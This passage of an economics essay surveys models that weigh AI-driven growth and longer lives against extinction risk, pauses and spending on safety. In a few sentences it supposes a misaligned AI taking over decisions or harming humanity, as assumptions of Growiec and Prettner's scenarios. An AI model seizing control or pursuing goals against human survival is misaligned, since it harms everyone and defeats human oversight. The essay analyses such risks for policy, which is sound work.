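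Both models assume that switching the AI off ends the danger and keeps the wealth. This is a big assumption. People would still know how to build the system, and an economy that had grown around it could hardly give it up painlessly. The 4.5 years that Jones's model recommends at γ = 2 are attractive only because society can get out afterwards. If it could not, the right comparison would be the all-or-nothing gamble, which the same people should refuse. (Staying at today's level of technology may have dangers of its own, which would count in favour of going on.)

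The growth and risk figures may also move in opposite directions. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones argues that growth depends on "weak links", the tasks that machines still do badly, so the large gains will come only once AI has automated nearly all of them. A bad actor needs to break only one link, for example by hacking the financial system. If AI added 5% growth a year instead of 10%, with the danger still at 1%, g ÷ δ would be 5, which is too low to justify starting in the original model at any of the three values of γ.

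### Waiting for a safer system

Jones acknowledges that a delay could be worthwhile if it lowered the risk, but his simple model has no such option. Houlden adds one, starting from 30% growth with AI and a 1% yearly risk. A six-month pause cuts that risk by either 5% or 10% of its value. In Houlden's results, the pause raises welfare only when γ is close to 1 and either the discount rate is low or the cut is the larger one. The gain is then up to 3.3% of the value of the whole discounted future. In the other cases the pause lowers welfare, by up to about 0.4%.

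The most risk-averse people gain least from caution, partly because they would use the AI so briefly. At these rates, under Jones's original rule, someone with γ = 1 would run it for 80 years and someone with γ = 2 for about five, so lowering the yearly risk benefits the second person much less.

But more risk-averse people also lose less by waiting. Recalculating the six-month case for γ = 2, with the smaller reduction in risk, gives a slight gain from pausing at discount rates of both 2% and 5%, where Houlden reports a loss. At γ = 2, the AI raises expected welfare by only about 1 to 3%, so people lose almost nothing by delaying it for six months.

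Houlden also looked for the best length of pause, assuming the danger falls by 10% or 20% for each year of waiting. In the original results, pausing was worthwhile only when γ was close to 1. Two of the pauses, of 5 and 13 years, would cut the yearly danger from 1% to 0.6% and 0.27% respectively. In August 2025 Houlden reported a mistake in the code that had led it to choices better than the nearby alternatives but not the best overall. With the code corrected, pausing is worthwhile in additional cases.

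The correction changes the model's results substantially. For γ = 2 and safety progress of 10% a year, the best pause is about 14 years at a discount rate of 2%, and about two and a half years at 5%. So a person can be averse to risk over consumption, favour a long pause, and still want to use the AI afterwards. These results depend on safety improving during the pause, which Houlden warns would be unlikely without investment in safety research.

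### How risk averse people are

The largest body of evidence on γ comes from how people save, spend and invest. People who dislike risk will hold assets that do badly in hard times only if the average return is high. In *People Are Less Risk-Averse than Economists Think* (2022, published in a journal in 2025 as *Relative Risk Aversion*), Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova collected 1,021 estimates from 92 studies of this kind. They found that publication bias, the tendency for striking or statistically significant results to be published, had inflated the average about sevenfold. After correction, the mean was 1 in economics research and between 2 and 7 in finance.

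Those two ranges fall on opposite sides of the divide in Jones's results. Elminejad and colleagues warn against using the economics figure to justify log utility (γ = 1). Under log utility, γ sets both how much people dislike risk and how reluctant they are to move consumption from one year to another, and evidence on the second suggests a γ of about 3. Both matter to someone weighing 40 years of rapid growth. The median of 1 in Drupp and colleagues' survey doesn't settle the value of γ either.

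Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, prefer values of risk aversion (γ) above 1, which they say most studies of individuals support. They calculate the highest one-time extinction risk that a planner should tolerate if AI raises growth to 30%. At a 3% discount rate, that risk is 45% with γ = 1, 0.28% with γ = 1.5, and roughly one in 90,000 with γ = 2.

These cutoffs fall far more steeply than Jones's, and risk aversion is only part of the reason. Jones resets his formula so that a year of life is worth six years of consumption at every γ, but Growiec and Prettner do not. Working backwards from their results, a year of life is worth about 11 years of consumption at γ = 1, 430 at γ = 1.5 and 47,000 at γ = 2. No regulator uses values close to the last two, so the tiny cutoffs should carry little weight. Both papers still show a sharp drop as γ rises above 1. Growiec and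 Prettner urge caution because nobody knows whether the way people spread spending over their lives is a good guide to how they would, or should, gamble with everyone's lives.

Another problem is that the evidence comes from ordinary ups and downs in people's finances. We cannot use it to estimate how much better life would be at 55 times today's consumption, which is what the log result depends on. Jones rejects γ = 1 mainly because he would never take the gamble it implies he should. That is a sensible way to find out one's preferences, but someone who chooses γ because it gives an acceptable answer about extinction cannot then cite the model as independent support for that answer.

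The people who decide whether to proceed may not share the public's γ. Growiec and Prettner expect the decision to fall to a few political leaders and heads of AI companies, who seem unusually willing to take risks, and Jones has voiced the same worry about entrepreneurs. In his model, though, rich founders have little reason to gamble for more money. At δ = 1%, someone with log utility who already spends $2.2 million a year has reached the stopping point and should not want the AI switched on. If such people proceed anyway, they either have a γ below 1 or want something other than consumption. In his 2025 talk, Jones suggested fame and the belief that rivals would build the technology regardless as possible reasons.

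## Longer lives and lower discounting in Jones's second model

An AI that could make the economy grow by 10% a year could probably also find cures for cancer and heart disease. Jones's first model in *The A.I. Dilemma* leaves out such cures, but his second includes them. People who would refuse a 10% risk of extinction in exchange for wealth may accept it if they also get longer lives. In the second model, caring more about the future can make a planner either more cautious or much bolder.

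### A single risk at the start

In the second model, society either adopts AI permanently or never uses it. Adoption brings a single, immediate risk of extinction, p. If people survive, growth is permanently faster and the death rate is perhaps lower.

Jones imagines a planner who adds up the welfare of everyone alive at each moment, discounting later welfare at the rate ρ:

U = ∫ e^(−ρt) × N(t) × u(c(t)) dt

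Here N(t) is the population t years from now and u(c) is again the worth of a year of life to someone who consumes c. Each year births add a fraction b to the population, deaths remove a fraction m, and consumption grows at the rate g. If today's consumption is 1 and γ, the risk aversion over consumption, is above 1, the total comes to

U = N(0) × [ū ÷ R − 1 ÷ ((γ − 1)(R + (γ − 1)g))]

R = ρ − b + m

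ū is the upper limit on the value of a year, and it equals 7 when γ = 2. R is the effective discount rate. Deaths raise it because they leave fewer people to enjoy later years, and births lower it. The risk cutoff is still one minus the ratio of U without AI to U with AI.

Jones sets ρ − b and m at 1% each, so R is 2%. Without AI, consumption grows at 2% a year, and with γ = 2, welfare per person is 7/0.02 − 1/0.04, or 325. In what Jones calls a singularity, AI makes consumption infinite from the first day. If the death rate doesn't change, each year is then worth 7, and welfare per person is 7/0.02, or 350. The cutoff is 1 − 325/350, or 7.1%.

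For a singularity without longer lives, the general formula is

risk cutoff = 1 ÷ (1 + (γ − 1)v) × R ÷ (R + (γ − 1)g₀)

where v is the value of a year of life today, six years of consumption, and g₀ is growth without AI. At γ = 2 this is 1/7 × 1/2. The first factor is the gap between life today and the best life that money could buy, as a share of the latter. The second is a half because ordinary growth would eventually close the gap anyway, and after discounting that is worth half as much as closing it at once.

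### What longer lives add

Jones then lets AI halve the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. His cutoffs are as follows.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

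At γ = 2, going from 10% growth to infinite consumption raises the cutoff by about two percentage points, while halving mortality raises it by 24 points. If AI halved mortality but did not raise growth, the cutoff would still be about 26%.

Longer lives matter so much because mortality and extinction risk are, as Jones puts it, "in the same units". To an individual, a 1% chance of dying of cancer this year and a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe are both a 1% chance of losing every later year. If AI removed the first risk but introduced the second, the person's chance of survival would not change, and any extra wealth would be a net gain.

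Suppose everyone agrees that the risk is 10% and that AI would bring 10% growth. With γ near 1 and no medical gains, the cutoff is 35%, so the planner should proceed. Raising γ to 2 lowers the cutoff to 4.9%, so the planner should not proceed. If AI also halves mortality, the cutoff at γ = 2 rises to 29%, and the planner should proceed.

The first of those reversals comes from a value judgement and the second from a forecast about medicine. The forecast doesn't have to be nearly as optimistic as Jones's. At γ = 2, cutting the death rate by about 11%, which would lengthen the average life from 100 years to 112, would raise the cutoff to 10%. The cures don't have to come immediately either. If mortality halved only after 20 years, the cutoff would be about 23%, compared with 29% if it halved at once.

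Risk aversion can still determine whether to accept the gamble when lives get longer, but over a different range of γ. At a 40% risk, someone with γ near 1 should accept the gamble for 10% growth and halved mortality, while someone with γ = 2 should refuse it. The difference between γ = 2 and γ = 3 no longer matters much.

People with a person-affecting view can use the same table. If b is zero, the formula counts only those alive at adoption, and Jones's figures then describe people who discount their own future at 1% a year. But a constant death rate of 1% implies that everyone, even a 90-year-old, will live another 100 years on average. If people instead had 40 years left on average, and successful AI doubled that to 80, the cutoff at γ = 2 and 10% growth would be about 40%, so on this point Jones's figures understate the case for proceeding.

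### When patience favours caution, and when it favours the gamble

Jones next lowers ρ − b from 1% to −0.45%. If births are 1% of the population each year, which would keep the population stable without AI, pure time preference falls from 2% to 0.55%, close to the median answer among economists. Because 0.55% is still positive, the negative ρ − b doesn't mean that the planner prefers later welfare to earlier welfare. These are his cutoffs when AI brings infinite consumption.

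| γ | Same mortality, ρ − b = 1% | Same mortality, ρ − b = −0.45% | Halved mortality, ρ − b = 1% | Halved mortality, ρ − b = −0.45% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 93% | 91% | 95% | 99% |
| 2 | 7.1% | 3.1% | 30% | 91% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 0.9% | 27% | 91% |

When γ = 2, moving from the higher discount rate to the lower one makes a 5% risk unacceptable if AI brings only wealth, but makes a 50% risk acceptable if AI also halves mortality. With births at 1%, both decisions change when ρ is about 1.1%, which is also the economists' mean.

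In the first case, patience makes the gamble less attractive because the advantage of infinite consumption shrinks over time. Today, infinite consumption would raise the value of a year of life from 6 to 7. After a century of ordinary 2% growth, people would be over seven times as rich and a year would already be worth 6.86, so infinite consumption would add only 0.14. A patient planner gives more weight to those later centuries, when AI would add little to the value of life but extinction would eliminate all of it. The cutoff therefore approaches zero as R approaches zero.

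In the second case, lower discounting increases AI's advantage. With births fixed at 1% of the population, halving the death rate permanently raises annual population growth by half a percentage point. Lower discounting cuts the effective rate R from 2% to 0.55% without AI, and from 1.5% to 0.05% with it. Welfare per person now alive rises nearly fourfold without AI, from 325 to about 1,230, and 30-fold with AI, from 467 to 14,000.

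Even without longer lives, the direction depends on γ. At 10% growth and γ = 1.01, the same drop in discounting raises the cutoff from 35% to about 56%, because near-log utility has no ceiling that ordinary growth would soon approach. The gap between 10% growth and 2% growth keeps getting more valuable. Growiec and Prettner find the same split in their own model, which has no mortality gains. With AI growth of 30%, lowering the discount rate from 3% to 1% raises the tolerable risk from 45% to 69% at γ = 1, but cuts it by almost 40% at γ = 2. (Their cutoffs at γ = 2 are implausibly tiny to begin with, so only the direction is informative.)

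This is consistent with Houlden's result that patient people with log utility should be less willing to start the AI, because the two models treat growth differently. In Houlden's model, society runs the AI for a limited time and then returns to 2% growth, so survivors keep a fixed lead over the world without AI, whereas in Jones's second model the lead widens for ever.

### Where the 91% comes from

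We should be suspicious of a model in which the planner would accept a nine-in-ten chance of killing everyone to halve the death rate. With R at 0.05%, half of the welfare in the successful future comes more than about 1,390 years from now. By then the population would be around 1,000 times what it would have been without AI, or more than eight trillion people if it would otherwise have stayed at today's 8.2 billion. The planner is therefore gambling mostly to add a vast number of people, rather than to lengthen the lives of those taking the risk.

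Jones recognizes that fixed birth rates make the population grow faster forever, and he gives a simpler example to show that his conclusion doesn't depend on this faster growth. Suppose N people are born each year, each lives for L years, each year of life is worth u, and nobody discounts. The world then contains N × L people, and its annual welfare is N × L × u. Doubling L doubles both, so a planner should accept a risk of up to 50%.

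The example shows that patient planners can accept very large risks even if the population doesn't grow forever. But the largest acceptable risk in the example is 50%, rather than 91%, so a planner who thinks the risk is 60% would no longer accept it. The example also leaves out the time a population takes to double after people start living longer. The next table includes that time and compares Jones's assumption about births with three alternatives. In every row, γ is 2, AI brings infinite consumption and halves mortality, and the population would be stable without AI.

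| Who is alive and who counts | Cutoff at ρ = 2% | At ρ = 0.55% | At ρ = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Births stay at 1% of a growing population (Jones) | 30% | 91% | Any risk short of certainty |
| The number of births each year stays the same | 23% | 34% | 46% |
| Only people alive at adoption count | 24% | 36% | 48% |
| Births fall so that the population stays the same | 7% | 3% | 0.7% |

So the 91% cutoff results largely from assuming that the population grows exponentially forever. At any ρ of 0.5% or below, Jones's total with AI is infinite, and the planner should take any risk short of certain extinction. With a constant number of births, lower discounting still raises the cutoff, but never above 50%. A 30% risk still goes from unacceptable to acceptable as ρ falls from 2% to 0.55%.

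The strangest result is in the last row, where people live twice as long but have fewer children, so the population stays the same. The planner then sees no gain from longer lives, and the cutoffs return to those for wealth alone. Jones's planner counts how many people are alive at each moment and how well they live, so two lives of 100 years are as good as one of 200. A total utilitarian might defend that, but most people who want a cure for cancer want to go on living themselves, and would not consider it just as good for someone else to take their place.

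### Putting less weight on numbers

Births could also change in the other direction. harsimony (2024), in *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, finds it odd that an AI able to double lifespans and produce infinite growth would not change the birth rate. The population might also include computer emulations of human minds, or AI systems, if their welfare matters morally. The post therefore replaces b − m with a single rate of population growth, which AI can change in any way.

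The accepted risk then rises linearly with population growth. With Jones's original figures for γ = 2 and infinite consumption, each extra half a percentage point of annual growth adds about 23 percentage points to the accepted risk, which reaches 100% at 2% growth. harsimony notes that a society making several such decisions by this rule would be certain to destroy itself eventually.

One remedy is to let additional people count for less as the population grows. Assuming that AI raises population growth from 1% to 2%, harsimony's post reports a risk cutoff of 52% if welfare rises in proportion to population, 36% if it rises with the logarithm of population, and 8% with a more steeply curved function. It gives 30% for Jones's original model. These value judgements differ only in how much weight they give to the number of people, but at a risk of 25%, the median of the post's list of published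 estimates, the last one changes the decision from proceeding with AI to not proceeding.

The logarithmic figure isn't reliable, however, because it depends on the units used to count people, which shouldn't affect a moral question. The post sets the starting population to 1 to simplify the algebra, on the grounds that shifting or rescaling a utility function makes no difference. That doesn't hold here, because extinction is fixed at zero and the logarithm of 1 is also zero, so today's population would be worth no more than extinction. If AI doubled a population of 8.2 billion, the acceptable risk would be about 3% if we counted in individuals and 25% if we counted in billions.

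Growiec and Prettner describe a welfare function without this defect, in which the planner multiplies average welfare by the population raised to a power ν between 0 and 1. Changing the units multiplies both sides of the comparison by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the result. At ν = 1 population size counts in full, as it does for Jones, and at ν = 0 only average welfare matters. In Jones's low-discounting case with γ = 2, this function gives a cutoff of 91% at ν = 1, about 47% at ν = 0.5 and 3% at ν = 0. Someone who agreed with Jones about everything else could therefore reach almost any recommendation by choosing ν.

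It is still an awkward way to express doubts about a population of trillions. Placing less value on a larger population also places less value on longer lives, because longer lives enter the calculation only by increasing the number of people alive. A person can reasonably think it would be wonderful to live for a second century without thinking the same about doubling the world's population.

### Two discount rates instead of one

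A later version of the model deals with this more directly. As Houlden describes it, the planner adds up whole lives instead of the people alive at each moment. Individuals discount the later years of their own lives at one rate, and the planner discounts the lives of later generations at another. A longer life then benefits the person who lives it, even if the population doesn't grow.

If each year of life is worth the same, a life is worth that amount divided by the sum of the person's own discount rate and the death rate. With a personal discount rate of 1%, halving the death rate from 1% to 0.5% lowers that sum from 2% to 1.5% and raises the value of a life by a third. The cutoff for acceptable risk is then 1 − 1.5/2, or 25%. Houlden gives this as the result for a singularity when the planner does not discount between generations. In slides for a July 2025 talk, *How Much Should We Spend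 to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones also puts the acceptable risk at about 25% for halved mortality, even with γ = 3, and adds that this holds "even if the social discount rate falls to zero". The 91% figure from the 2023 working paper no longer seems to apply after the change.

The planner's discount rate, which sets how much weight each generation gets, now matters very little because every generation gains the same proportion of extra life. With γ = 2, infinite consumption and a constant number of births, lowering the rate from 2% to zero reduces the cutoff only from about 28% to 25%, which slightly favours caution.

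The personal discount rate matters much more and works in the opposite direction, so lowering it raises the cutoff. When the planner does not discount between generations, the cutoff is 12.5% if people discount their own later years at 3%, 25% at 1%, and 50% if they do not discount them at all. At a 20% risk, a society whose people discount their later years at 3% should therefore refuse the AI, while one whose people discount them at 1% should adopt it, even though both weigh all generations equally.

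## Safety spending justified by the lives of people now alive

Because people value their lives so highly, they may accept a large gamble to live longer, and they should also be willing to pay a lot to improve the odds. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, works out what share of its income a society should spend on making AI safer. His main calculations give no weight to future generations.

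### The price of a one per cent risk

Jones again uses a value of statistical life of about $10 million. Economists infer such figures from the money people accept or pay for small changes in their risk of death, such as the extra pay workers want for riskier jobs. If 100 people would each pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

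So avoiding a 1% risk is worth $100,000 a person, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). That is a lot for one year but less surprising as the price of protecting perhaps 40 more years of life. If the danger is 20 years away, people could spread the payment over that time at about $5,000 a year, or roughly 5 to 6% of GDP. The calculation stretches the evidence, because most of those job risks are far smaller than 1%, and people run short of money when paying to avoid larger risks.

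Jones uses the Covid-19 pandemic as a comparison. The United States lost nearly 4% of GDP as people cut back on economic activity in response to a disease with a mortality risk of about 0.3%. At $10 million a life, avoiding that risk would have been worth $30,000 a person, or 35% of a year's GDP per person. Jones doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount, and Covid mostly killed older people, who had fewer years to lose. But the pandemic shows that a country will accept a large economic loss to protect people now alive, at least when the deaths are visible.

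### The spending model

In Jones's model, a single extinction risk arrives after T years. Until then, society spends a share s of its GDP on safety every year, which leaves a catastrophe probability of

p(s) = p₀ × [1 − φ + φ(1 − ξ)^(Ts)]

Here p₀ is the risk without any spending, φ is the fraction of that risk that spending could remove at most, and ξ is the share of that removable risk that would be eliminated if society spent one year's GDP. Society should keep spending until the next dollar would do as much good through ordinary consumption as through saving lives.

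For his baseline, Jones sets p₀ at 1%, T at ten years, and both φ and ξ at one half. He sets risk aversion over consumption (γ) at 2 and assumes people discount the future at 1% a year. An average American's remaining life is worth 180 years of consumption today. Jones lowers that by a quarter because someone who is 40 now will have about 30 years left, not 40, when the risk arrives.

The best share is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, or about $4.6 trillion a year for the United States. Spending that much would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones then changes one assumption at a time.

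| Change from the baseline | Best share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The risk arrives after 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

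When spending is very effective, the best share to spend is lower, because society can remove most of the risk with less money. In the last row, Jones adds a generation as large as today's population and values each of its lives at twice the value of a 40-year-old's remaining life. That triples what society loses if the catastrophe happens.

Nobody knows the risk or how much spending would reduce it, so Jones also runs 10 million simulations with randomly drawn inputs. The initial risk varies between 0 and 2%, the fraction of it that spending can remove between 0 and 1, and the value of a life between $5 million and $15 million. With no weight on future generations, the best share of GDP to spend on safety averages 8.1%. The best share is zero in a third of the simulations and at least 1% in 65% of them. The average rises to 18.4% if one future generation counts, and to 20.7% if the initial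 risk can be as high as 10%.

### Ten years of spending at the price of one

These shares are too high for the value of life that Jones assumes. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs 1.58 years of consumption. In return, each person's risk of death falls by a third of a percentage point, which is worth only 0.6 years even if a life is worth the full 180 years of consumption. The baseline plan therefore costs more than two and a half times what it is worth.

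The mismatch arises because the March 2025 version of Jones's paper counts ten years of spending when calculating how much safety it buys, but only one year of the sacrifice. If we count all ten years of sacrifice and change nothing else, the best share to spend in the baseline is zero. Spending becomes worthwhile only when the initial risk is above about 2.4%.

The missing factor is ten, so Jones's 15.8% is correct for an initial risk of 10%, and his 8.3% for a risk of 5%. A survey of AI researchers that he cites found median risk estimates of 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded. His conclusion that a selfish society should spend heavily therefore still holds at the researchers' estimates, but not at the 1% he uses himself.

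At 1%, the right amount to spend now depends on whose lives count. It is zero if only people alive today count, and about 2.7% of GDP if one future generation counts too. In a rough recalculation of the simulations, a selfish society would spend nothing in about five out of six draws if the risk is at most 2%, and in about half if it can reach 10%.

The answer "nothing" depends on assumptions that Jones chose without any data on what safety research achieves. Under those assumptions, a programme costing 1% of GDP for ten years would lower a 1% risk of catastrophe by only 0.03 percentage points, and it would have to lower the risk by about 0.08 points to pay for itself. The first projects might well achieve more than his formula implies.

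### Accepting a risk and paying to reduce it

In Jones's earlier paper, a planner with γ = 2 should accept a risk of up to 29% if AI would bring 10% growth and halve mortality. This is consistent with paying large sums to remove a much smaller risk, because the two papers make different comparisons. The earlier paper compares risky AI with never having AI. The later one assumes that somebody will develop AI anyway and compares a more dangerous version with a safer one.

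With γ = 1, 3% discounting and 30% growth, the planner in Growiec and Prettner's model should accept an immediate extinction risk of up to 45% rather than give up the AI. The same planner should also be willing to give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% risk. That sacrifice is smaller than it sounds, because at 30% growth consumption would return to today's level within seven years.

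A pause could also make AI safer, but some people now alive would die because of the delay. Suppose, as in the earlier comparison with Barnett, that a year's delay leads to the deaths of 0.75% of the population. If each life is valued at $10 million, the loss is $75,000 per person in the population, compared with $850 per person for spending 1% of GDP on safety for a year. The $75,000 is probably too high, since AI would not save everyone who dies during the delay and many of them are old. Even so, someone who cares only about people now alive has good reason to try spending first, unless a pause would reduce the risk far more than spending would.

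### Whether the money would work

In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, the economist Danial Lashkari doubts that society can spend on safety without slowing progress. He points out that most of the measures in a well-known list of proposals would also affect how AI develops. If safety spending slows AI down, people lose some cures and growth while they wait, and the decision again resembles the one about whether to pause.

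He also finds it less clear what the money would achieve than it was with Covid, when the deaths and the costs of prevention were both easy to identify. Climate change is a closer comparison in some ways, though its trends are more predictable than AI's. He puts current US spending on preventing climate change at 0.6 to 1.2% of GDP. Total AI investment was about 1% of US GDP when he was writing, so under Jones's baseline, society would have spent nearly 16 times as much on making AI safe as on building it. It is hard to see how researchers could have used that much money well.

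The probability of catastrophe is uncertain as well. Lashkari warns that the survey of AI researchers may suffer from overconfidence and from how its questions frame the risk. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects on a more basic point: Jones assumes that a misaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with ours, would harm people, when it might have reasons to help them. If so, safety spending has less risk to remove. Lashkari also suggests that uncertainty could favour more spending, since a society might prefer to prepare for the highest probability of catastrophe it finds plausible. Jones's model leaves this out because it uses expected values.

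### Who would pay

Jones models a society that spends its own money to protect itself. Chevalier (2025) points out in *Existential AI risk* that no such single payer exists for a danger that threatens the whole world. People who stayed at home during the pandemic mainly protected themselves, and governments that paid for vaccines could give them to their own citizens first. But if the United States paid to make AI safe, it would protect the whole world's population, of which Americans are only about 4%.

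Chevalier uses defence against asteroids as an example of what governments pay in such a case. She estimates that American efforts cost at most $3 billion and halved a yearly risk to the US population of about 2.4 in a million. Over ten years, this would save about 4,000 American lives in expectation, at roughly $0.75 million each. Jones uses a value of $7.5 million per life.

Her estimate treats an asteroid that destroys one American city as if it killed the whole population. If we count only the asteroids that could end civilisation, the implied value rises to about $1.2 million, which is still far too low. Europe spends about half as much per person, and other countries spend almost nothing. Lack of public support doesn't seem to explain the low spending, since only 9% of Americans in a 2023 survey thought NASA should not work on asteroid defence.

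One possible explanation is that people consider extinction less bad than the sum of the individual deaths. Chevalier thinks they may also find it hard to judge very small probabilities, which would be a worse problem with AI because even experts disagree about the odds. Countries can also leave others to pay. Because AI, unlike asteroids, offers a profit, they might go further and speed up their own development while a rival holds back, so that one country's caution achieves little.

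Jones sees similar incentives among AI companies, each of which may reason that slowing down alone would change nothing. In an article published by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), he suggests both taxing AI chips to fund safety research and setting up international controls like those on nuclear weapons. A chip tax would settle who pays within one country, but that country could still lose business to others without the tax.

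### When a planner should refuse to build it

Growiec and Prettner consider dangers that Jones's single gamble leaves out. In their scenarios, AI takes over the world's main decisions and the economy grows much faster. Its goals may conflict with human survival from the start, or the conflict may appear only later, when nobody can correct them. In the alternative, AI does not take over and growth stays at 1.75% a year.

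With growth of 30% after the takeover, 3% discounting and γ = 1.5, the cutoff for an immediate risk is the 0.28% mentioned earlier. If extinction is certain but delayed, the planner should build the AI only if extinction is at least 196 years away. If there is a 0.003% risk of extinction at the start and a further risk after 50 years, the planner should build it only if the later risk is below about 1.2%. If the hazard rate rises as people get richer, in proportion to the logarithm of consumption, the planner should never build it.

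These answers depend mostly on γ. At γ = 0.7, with the same growth and discounting, the planner should accept any immediate risk short of certain extinction, because the value of ever-rising consumption has no upper limit and grows faster than discounting shrinks it. At γ = 2, the planner should refuse almost any risk. Pure time preference matters most when extinction comes late. At γ = 1.5, lowering the rate of pure time preference from 3% to 0.2% moves the earliest acceptable date for certain extinction from 196 years away to about 3,600 years away.

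The cutoffs are also tiny because Growiec and Prettner's formula gives a year of life a very high value when γ is above 1. The next table shows the cutoffs for immediate extinction if a year of life is instead worth six years of consumption, which is Jones's figure.

| γ | Growiec and Prettner's cutoff | Cutoff with Jones's value of life |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 8% |

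At a 10% risk and γ = 1.5, using Jones's value of life changes the advice from refusing the AI to building it. Raising γ to 2 changes it back. So risk aversion over consumption can still determine whether to build the AI, even though neither value of γ now requires AI to be almost perfectly safe.

Lashkari puts γ at 0.3 to 0.8, lower than any value in the table, based on estimates of how the value of a statistical life rises with income. Values this low would favour building the AI even at very high risks.

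### Impatience caused by extinction risk

People who come to believe that extinction is likely may also start to care less about the future. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, argue that this weakens their incentive to prevent it. In the model, M is the yearly chance that humanity dies out, and m is the yearly chance that an individual dies of anything else. A benefit t years away is then worth the following fraction of the same benefit today:

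for a selfish person: [(1 − M)(1 − m)]^t

for someone who cares equally about their descendants: (1 − M)^t

The second formula assumes a stable population. A selfish person has the same reason to discount future benefits whether the danger is cancer or human extinction, since either would stop them enjoying those benefits. Someone who cares about their descendants can discount less for their own death, because their children may still be alive to benefit, but this doesn't apply to extinction, which would kill their children too.

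Suppose M rises from 0.1% to 1%. For the person who cares about descendants, a benefit 50 years away is then worth 61% of the same benefit today, down from 95%. A project that costs 80 today and brings a benefit of 100 in 50 years is worthwhile at the lower risk but not at the higher one. Fear of extinction in the meantime can therefore make people less willing to pay for a project that would prepare humanity for a later danger.

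Investors have a similar reason to pay less for distant profits. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) assumes a 0.1% chance each year of a singularity, a sudden leap in AI that makes AI companies far more valuable. In its model, if the chance that this leap kills everyone rises from zero to 20%, the price of AI shares falls from 10.4 to 10.2 times their yearly dividends. The effect is small but in the direction that Growiec and Prettner predict.

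They allow one exception to the paradox, for measures that people believe will lower M. The value of lowering M depends on the rate of pure time preference, ρ, which their model leaves out. If each year of survival is equally good, the whole future is worth about 1/(ρ + M) years of present wellbeing. The table shows how much halving M would add to this value.

| Pure time preference, ρ | Gain from halving M when it is 0.1% | Gain from halving M when it is 1% |
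|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 years | 100 years |
| 0.5% | 15 years | 33 years |
| 3% | 0.5 years | 3.6 years |

For someone with no pure time preference, halving the larger danger is worth less than halving the smaller one, because humanity would probably still not last long, but with a time preference of 0.5% or 3% a year it is worth more. The paradox is strongest for the most patient people, and it arises only when the danger continues year after year. It doesn't apply to the single risk in Jones's spending model, where survivors face no further danger from AI and a higher initial risk makes society willing to spend more.

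## Growth when standing still is also dangerous

Most of the models so far assume that a world without advanced AI is safe. In Jones's models, a planner who refuses the gamble faces no further chance of extinction. But nuclear weapons and laboratories that can alter viruses already exist. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) therefore ask which rate of technological progress gives humanity the best chance of never destroying itself. (Trammell raised the earlier objection about new products, and Leopold Aschenbrenner is a former OpenAI employee.) They find that the safest rate is typically above zero and may easily be high. Up to that rate, faster progress makes people richer and safer.

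Bostrom's total utilitarian, who seems bound to support a pause, may instead want faster technology if slow progress adds to the risk. This could be so even if they care nothing for wealth.

### State risk and transition risk

State risk is danger that builds up the longer a society stays at one level of technology. For example, someone might use nuclear weapons in any year that arsenals exist. Transition risk is danger incurred once, by moving to a new level, as when a laboratory first creates a new virus or a company first switches on a new kind of AI. *State vs. step risk*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces the distinction to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Waiting adds to state risk but not to transition risk, which people avoid altogether if they never make the move.

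Suppose, for illustration, that existing technology carries a 0.1% risk of extinction each year until a fix arrives. If the fix is 100 years away, the chance of extinction before then is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5%. If progress is twice as fast, the fix arrives in 50 years and the chance is about 4.9%. For someone who only wants humanity to survive, doubling the speed is worthwhile if it adds less than about 4.6 percentage points of transition risk.

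### Less time at each dangerous level

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) set out the mathematics in an earlier version with the same title. In their simplest model, the hazard rate δ depends only on the level of technology, A, and

chance of surviving for good = e^(−X)

where X is the hazard rate added up over all future years. Progress takes the world through each level once, so each level contributes its hazard rate multiplied by the time spent there. Doubling the speed of progress halves that time, and therefore halves X. This holds even if the next few levels are more dangerous than the present one, because the world has to pass through them anyway.

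If technology never becomes safe enough, X is infinite and a catastrophe is certain at any speed of progress. The chance of surviving for good is then zero, so faster progress can't lower it. Stopping forever also makes X infinite, unless today's technology is perfectly safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine sending the world back to 1924. The yearly danger might be lower, but humanity would have to relive the nuclear standoffs of the past century, and if this were repeated enough times, one of the standoffs would presumably end in disaster.

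They also calculate the effect of technology suddenly jumping ten years ahead. If the hazard rate is 0.1% and grows by 2% a year, humanity would skip about 1.1 percentage points of risk. In their simulation, the chance of surviving for good would rise from roughly 65% to 65.7%.

The next decade would be more dangerous, however. On the same figures, the chance of a catastrophe within ten years would rise from about 1.1% to 1.3%. Someone who cared only about getting through that decade should oppose the jump, while someone who cared about the whole future should welcome it. In slides for a January 2025 talk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that concern for the short term can be a reason to slow technology down. (The jump would also make people 22% richer, so many short-sighted people would probably accept it.)

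### Why a richer society may buy more safety

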